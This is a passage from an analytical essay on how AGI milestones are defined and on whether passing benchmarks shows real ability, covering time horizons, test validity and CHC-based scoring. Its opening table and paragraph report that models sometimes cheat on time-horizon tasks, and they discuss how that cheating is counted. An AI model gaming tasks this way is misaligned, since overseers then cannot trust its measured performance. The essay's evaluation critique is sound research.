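| As success | 60% | 24 hours |
| They drop those attempts | 53% | 18 hours |
| As failure | 45% | 13 hours |

Counting cheating as failure seems right for a milestone about useful work, though it may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. With a threshold of sixteen hours, whether the model reaches the milestone would depend on how cheating is counted, so the definition has to include that rule.

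Like the index, the horizon can hide uneven abilities. The November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system could therefore have a long horizon on programming tasks and a much shorter one on research that needs judgement.

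Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already happening. He compares METR's horizon, and forecasts that extend it using Epoch AI's index, with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast. This comparison is imperfect because staff may give vaguer and harder work to a better model, which would keep its measured horizon down. But a milestone meant to describe work inside a company should count such messy tasks, even if that makes the scale less precise.

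## What passing a test shows about ability

Naam's complaint that time horizons overstate what AI can do inside a company is about *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the ability the test claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. Branford and Kraft draw on that work to stress that testers must first decide which quality they mean. A software engineer who asks about a model's "mathematical ability" may care only about correct answers in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how the model's mathematics resembles human thinking. A test that is valid for the engineer could therefore be useless to the scientist.

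### Coverage, agreement and prediction

One kind of evidence is coverage, or *content validity*, which is whether the questions sample the whole ability or only the part that is easy to test. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned its reliability. None concerned self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. A system could therefore get full marks on all these public benchmarks without giving a regulator any evidence about loss of control.

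Testers also check whether scores agree with related measures (*convergent validity*) and differ from unrelated ones (*discriminant validity*). Scores on an arithmetic test should correlate more strongly with scores on other arithmetic tests than with scores on reading tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that the word problems in GSM8K require reading comprehension as well as arithmetic. If GSM8K scores correlated as strongly with reading scores as with arithmetic scores, a low score could mean that a model had misread the questions.

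The most useful evidence for a milestone is usually *criterion validity*, or agreement with an outcome outside the test. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested 35 model configurations on office tasks such as pulling figures from spreadsheets and databases. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and the newer Llama 4 and Qwen 3 models did not always beat their predecessors. However, the outcome in this study was itself a benchmark, built from 19 question templates and promoted to businesses by Roig's employer, Kamiwaza. An outside outcome would be whether offices that used the better-scoring models had fewer mistakes in their reports.

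### From a pass to an ability

Anyone who concludes that a system has an ability because it passed a test relies on four premises:

1. The marking is right, so the system earned its score.
2. The system would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. It succeeded by using the ability, and not by some other route.
4. The ability extends to tasks that the test leaves out.

All four can fail for people too, but examiners know a lot about how people fail.

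Scoring can go wrong in ways that no human examiner would think to check. Caban mentions a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, presumably because the correct result in those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged.

Human exams can also be a poor sample of the questions a machine might face. AIME, an American mathematics contest that many AI benchmarks reuse, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues warn that good results on such problems would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. Roig describes an experiment in which researchers added one irrelevant clause to mathematics questions, and the scores of models from 2024 fell by up to 65%. People get distracted too, so without human scores on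 the altered questions it is hard to say how much of this weakness is specific to machines.

How a system reaches its answers matters only for some milestones. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that benchmarks work well when the task is itself the goal, such as reading X-ray images correctly. If a system reads them correctly year after year, a hospital has little reason to care whether it "understands" anatomy. The method matters when the test is meant to show a broader ability. For example, a system might answer common-sense questions by sorting sentences into two classes with a trick that works only on sentences of that form.

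### Why a lawyer's exam says less about a machine

The fourth premise, that ability extends beyond the test, is much safer to assume of people than of AI systems. Someone who passes an American bar exam has normally spent years studying law. They can also telephone a client, remember the conversation the next day, and ask a colleague for help when they are stuck. The exam doesn't test these abilities, and doesn't need to, because nearly everyone who passes has them or will soon learn them.

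In 2023, Forbes reported that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of the lawyers trying to pass the bar, as Branford and Kraft recall. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Roig quotes, replied, "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." They also thought that professional exams put too much weight on what language models do well.

Suppose that nine out of ten people who pass the bar exam can competently interview a client. That figure describes people who prepared in the usual way, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that GPT-4 can do the same. Similarly, most strong human chess players can play draughts, but a chess program's rating isn't evidence that the program can.

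AI tools look less capable in legal work than on the bar exam. Vendors advertised that the design of their legal-research tools prevented hallucinations, but a later evaluation cited in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Newer tools may well do better, but a bar exam score could not have revealed the problem, because the exam does not require candidates to find and cite real cases from a database.

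Medical exams also test only part of what a doctor does. A written licensing question typically gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results and asks for the diagnosis. A doctor has to find out these facts, sometimes from a patient who hides his blackouts to keep his driving licence. Medical students learn to do this under supervision, and licensing authorities require that training as well as the exam. So a pass was never meant to be sufficient evidence of competence, even for people, and an AI company that announces one has shown only that its model meets the written requirement.

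A machine's failures are also harder to interpret than a person's. A person who cannot remember a short list overnight is unlikely to be doing advanced mathematics, but GPT-5 could do the mathematics without being able to remember the list. Failing an easy question is therefore weak evidence that a machine will fail harder ones, and a milestone has to include separate tests for abilities that examiners can assume in people.

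### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

Bean and colleagues checked how much evidence benchmark makers provide that their benchmarks are valid. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| What the paper does | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
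| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The top rows are weaker than they look. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concern something researchers define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely agreed definition. In the second row, "evidence" can mean only that a benchmark's authors suggest their design captures what users want.

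These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which could be better or worse and are often the ones developers cite in launch announcements.

Of these supposedly new benchmarks, 42.6% contain at least some questions taken from existing ones. A benchmark published last month may therefore include questions that have been online for years. Bean and colleagues recommend writing new questions, partly because of contamination and partly because reusing a dataset means accepting its original choice of tasks.

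Their own example is GSM8K, which they judge generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised the scores. They are more doubtful that those scores are evidence of "logical reasoning". The questions and answer key are the same in both cases, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what it is valid for.

### Can any fixed test measure general ability?

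Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed dataset can measure general ability. They illustrate this with a children's story in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

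Researchers treated the benchmarks ImageNet and GLUE as general, though neither ImageNet's categories nor GLUE's tasks were derived from a theory of seeing or of understanding language. ImageNet's categories come from 12 branches of an English word database, including fish, furniture and fruit. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% from China. GLUE is a collection of language tests. Its creators chose the tasks from 30 proposals they gathered informally from colleagues, and screened them largely for practical problems such as licensing and awkward file formats.

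In January 2021, Microsoft said that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues discuss claims narrower than AGI, such as general language understanding. Their argument is stronger against claims of AGI, because AGI is supposed to include language understanding and much more.

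"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that even a much larger test would not measure general ability, because no test can cover everything. It recommends benchmarks for specific tasks with a known purpose, along with other methods, such as tests designed to expose particular weaknesses and experiments that remove one component of a system at a time.

The museum comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a test doesn't have to contain everything if its questions are a fair sample. An examiner who watches a candidate drive on a few streets still learns something about how the candidate will drive elsewhere. The main difficulty is that "language understanding" and "general intelligence" have no list to sample from, like the streets of a town or the occupations used for GDPval, so whoever chooses the questions also decides what those terms mean.

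Raji and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on averages. Wagstaff notes that 80% accuracy might be good enough for sorting irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat. A general milestone that sets one percentage for every task ignores such differences.

### An AGI definition based on human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory (CHC), a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The psychologists gave people many different tests, looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well, and treated each group as a measure of one ability. General intelligence is at the top of the map, with broad abilities such as visual processing below it and dozens of narrow ones below those.

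The definition turns the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
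| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The project's website also gives scores for only these two models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the totals don't show how later systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra would score.

Much of the marking relies on established tests. A system earns marks for chemistry or European history by getting a 5, the top grade, on an Advanced Placement exam, which American schoolchildren take for college credit. Roughly the top fifth of candidates get a 5. For writing, it needs 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The marking also uses older AI benchmarks. For instance, scoring above 85% on WinoGrande is strong evidence of a skill worth 1% of the total, whereas solving Winograd problems is one of the four requirements in Metaculus's weak question.

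Most of these passing scores count only if the system also clears checks for memorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, so an evaluator can withhold credit if they think the system did well on the dataset without mastering the task.

The definition deals with the bar exam problem better than most. It tests both mathematics and the ability to remember yesterday's conversation, so it doesn't assume that a system with the first has the second. The definition is less thorough within domains, where the same problem remains on a smaller scale. A system gets full marks for science if it passes two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it might know no chemistry. A person with a 5 in physics and biology would probably know some chemistry, but those scores don't support the same inference about a machine.

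The definition also has trouble with "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that stores no memories can reread a transcript of every earlier conversation, if the transcript fits into its working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the term, regard this as an inefficient workaround that fails once weeks of material have accumulated. But people use diaries too, so it isn't obvious how an evaluator should score a system that keeps good notes. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition also doesn't say whether a system that acts only when prompted can qualify.

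### Objections to the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues say that equal weights are one reasonable choice among many, but the choice has a large effect on the total. The top row below gives their published scores, and the other rows combine the same domain scores using different rules.

| Rule for combining the domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, added up | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics at 20% each; the other seven share 40% | 41% | 74% |
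| Storing and retrieving memories count as one domain out of nine | 28% | 61% |
| An average that penalises weak domains (the square of the mean square root) | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean (the ten scores multiplied, then the tenth root) | 0% | 0% |

The third rule is plausible because *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a version of the human theory with 16 broad abilities, in which storing and retrieving memories are a single ability. The last two rules reflect the objection in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) that adding domain scores lets strong domains make up for missing ones. A person with a severe deficit in one faculty usually struggles in general, so the paper recalculates the score using a range of averages that differ in how much they lower the result for weak domains.

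The choice of domains matters even more. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains and gives half of the weight to sensing and movement. Under that scheme, a system without a body could never score above 50%.

The objections about weights matter less for the milestone than for headlines about partial scores. With the threshold at 100%, a system needs full marks in all ten domains, which gives it 100% under every rule in the table. The weights do affect the score behind the claim that GPT-5 was "57% of the way to AGI", though that phrase is dubious under any of them. Lowering the threshold to 90% would make the weights matter for the milestone too.

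### Do human abilities divide up the same way in machines?

Psychologists identified the abilities in the human theory by finding which test scores correlate across people. Nobody has shown that the same groups of scores, called factors, exist in AI systems. Zhu lists earlier attempts to find factors in language models. One study found three in 29 models, and another found eight in 60. The number of factors found depends on the models, the tests and the statistical rule for counting them.

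In an August 2026 study, Zhu tests whether "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work, measure anything that general benchmarks do not. The study uses a July leaderboard snapshot of 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, are economic. The main results come from the only 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reports the hypotheses that failed.

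The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor after removing the effect of a model's release date, as they should if they measure a separate ability. They did not form one, and a single general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a single general factor or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1. This gain was small but unlikely to be chance (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). But it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well overall.

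The two results are compatible. Three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so a single index apparently misses something that affects the whole set, not just the economic tasks. As a milestone, a high general score therefore doesn't establish how well a system will do on GDPval, and a high GDPval score isn't clear evidence of a separate talent for paid work. Neither test involves actual paid work. Scores on one benchmark were predicted from scores on others, including the other economic benchmarks.

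Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, which is a reason for caution about the fourth premise. Abilities may be correlated across AI models largely because developers improve many of them at once, and the pattern could break if one developer concentrates on mathematics and neglects other abilities.

### Why several sound inferences may not add up

A claim as large as AGI usually rests on several studies. In July 2026 Reynolds argued that each study can be sound and the conclusion still unsupported. For example, a model scores well on a broad set of tests, so people credit it with general reasoning. They then expect a product built on the model to do legal research, expect lawyers to catch its mistakes, and approve it for use with clients, even though the benchmark measured only the model's test performance.

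Combining the results of two accurate studies can produce a wrong estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that one study finds that a legal tool makes a serious error in 10% of its memos, and another finds that reviewing lawyers catch 80% of serious errors. Together, these rates suggest that 2% of memos reach clients with a serious error. But the second study used memos by junior lawyers, whose mistakes tend to be easy to spot. If the tool's errors are plausible invented cases, and reviewers catch only 40% of them, the figure is 6%.

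Reynolds recommends comparing the end of each inference with the start of the next on five points: the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If they differ on any point, the argument needs evidence that the difference doesn't matter. A firm can instead check a sample of finished memos, which makes both the chain of inferences and the benchmark unnecessary.

If a test is poorly linked to the ability it is meant to measure, adding questions of the same kind will not fix the problem. Reynolds explains this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence so far fits both descriptions, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a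 thousand correct answers about a legal text in the prompt fit both "can reason about law" and "can answer questions about a text in front of it", and another thousand would fit both equally well. To separate the two, an evaluator needs a task on which they predict different results, such as finding the relevant law without being given it.

Caban tries to quantify such losses by multiplying the shares of valid signal that each part of a benchmark keeps. If the tasks keep 70%, the simulated users 80% and the marking 75%, at most 42% survives. Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb, and it should be treated as one. He applied it to five benchmark configurations and could not measure the marking term in any of them.

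### Whether an old test is more valid

A test's age helps most with evidence that its scores predict later performance, because collecting that evidence requires giving the test and waiting to see how the test-takers do. An old exam may have decades of such records. Critics can check how well the questions cover the ability on the day a test comes out. Checking whether its scores agree with those of a related test takes perhaps a few weeks, the time needed to run existing systems on both.

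A century of research on human abilities supports inferences from test scores about people, but it does not automatically support the same inferences about AI systems. Aguilera Briones makes this distinction for the ten-domain definition, arguing that the theory is independent of any AI company, but that the choices of how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the result are recent and need their own justification. Old AI benchmarks have a milder form of the problem. Suppose that in 2023 a coding benchmark ranked models in much the same order as programmers who used them at work. Developers may since have trained their models for that benchmark, so the two rankings may no longer match.

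An old test has an advantage over a new one only if someone keeps checking it on current systems. An evaluator could do this fairly quickly by giving ten recent models both the test and a random sample of the work that the milestone refers to, then seeing whether the models rank in the same order on both and whether those that pass the test can still do the work. A new test needs the same check before anyone relies on it, and its makers can't rely on the result for an older test with a similar name.
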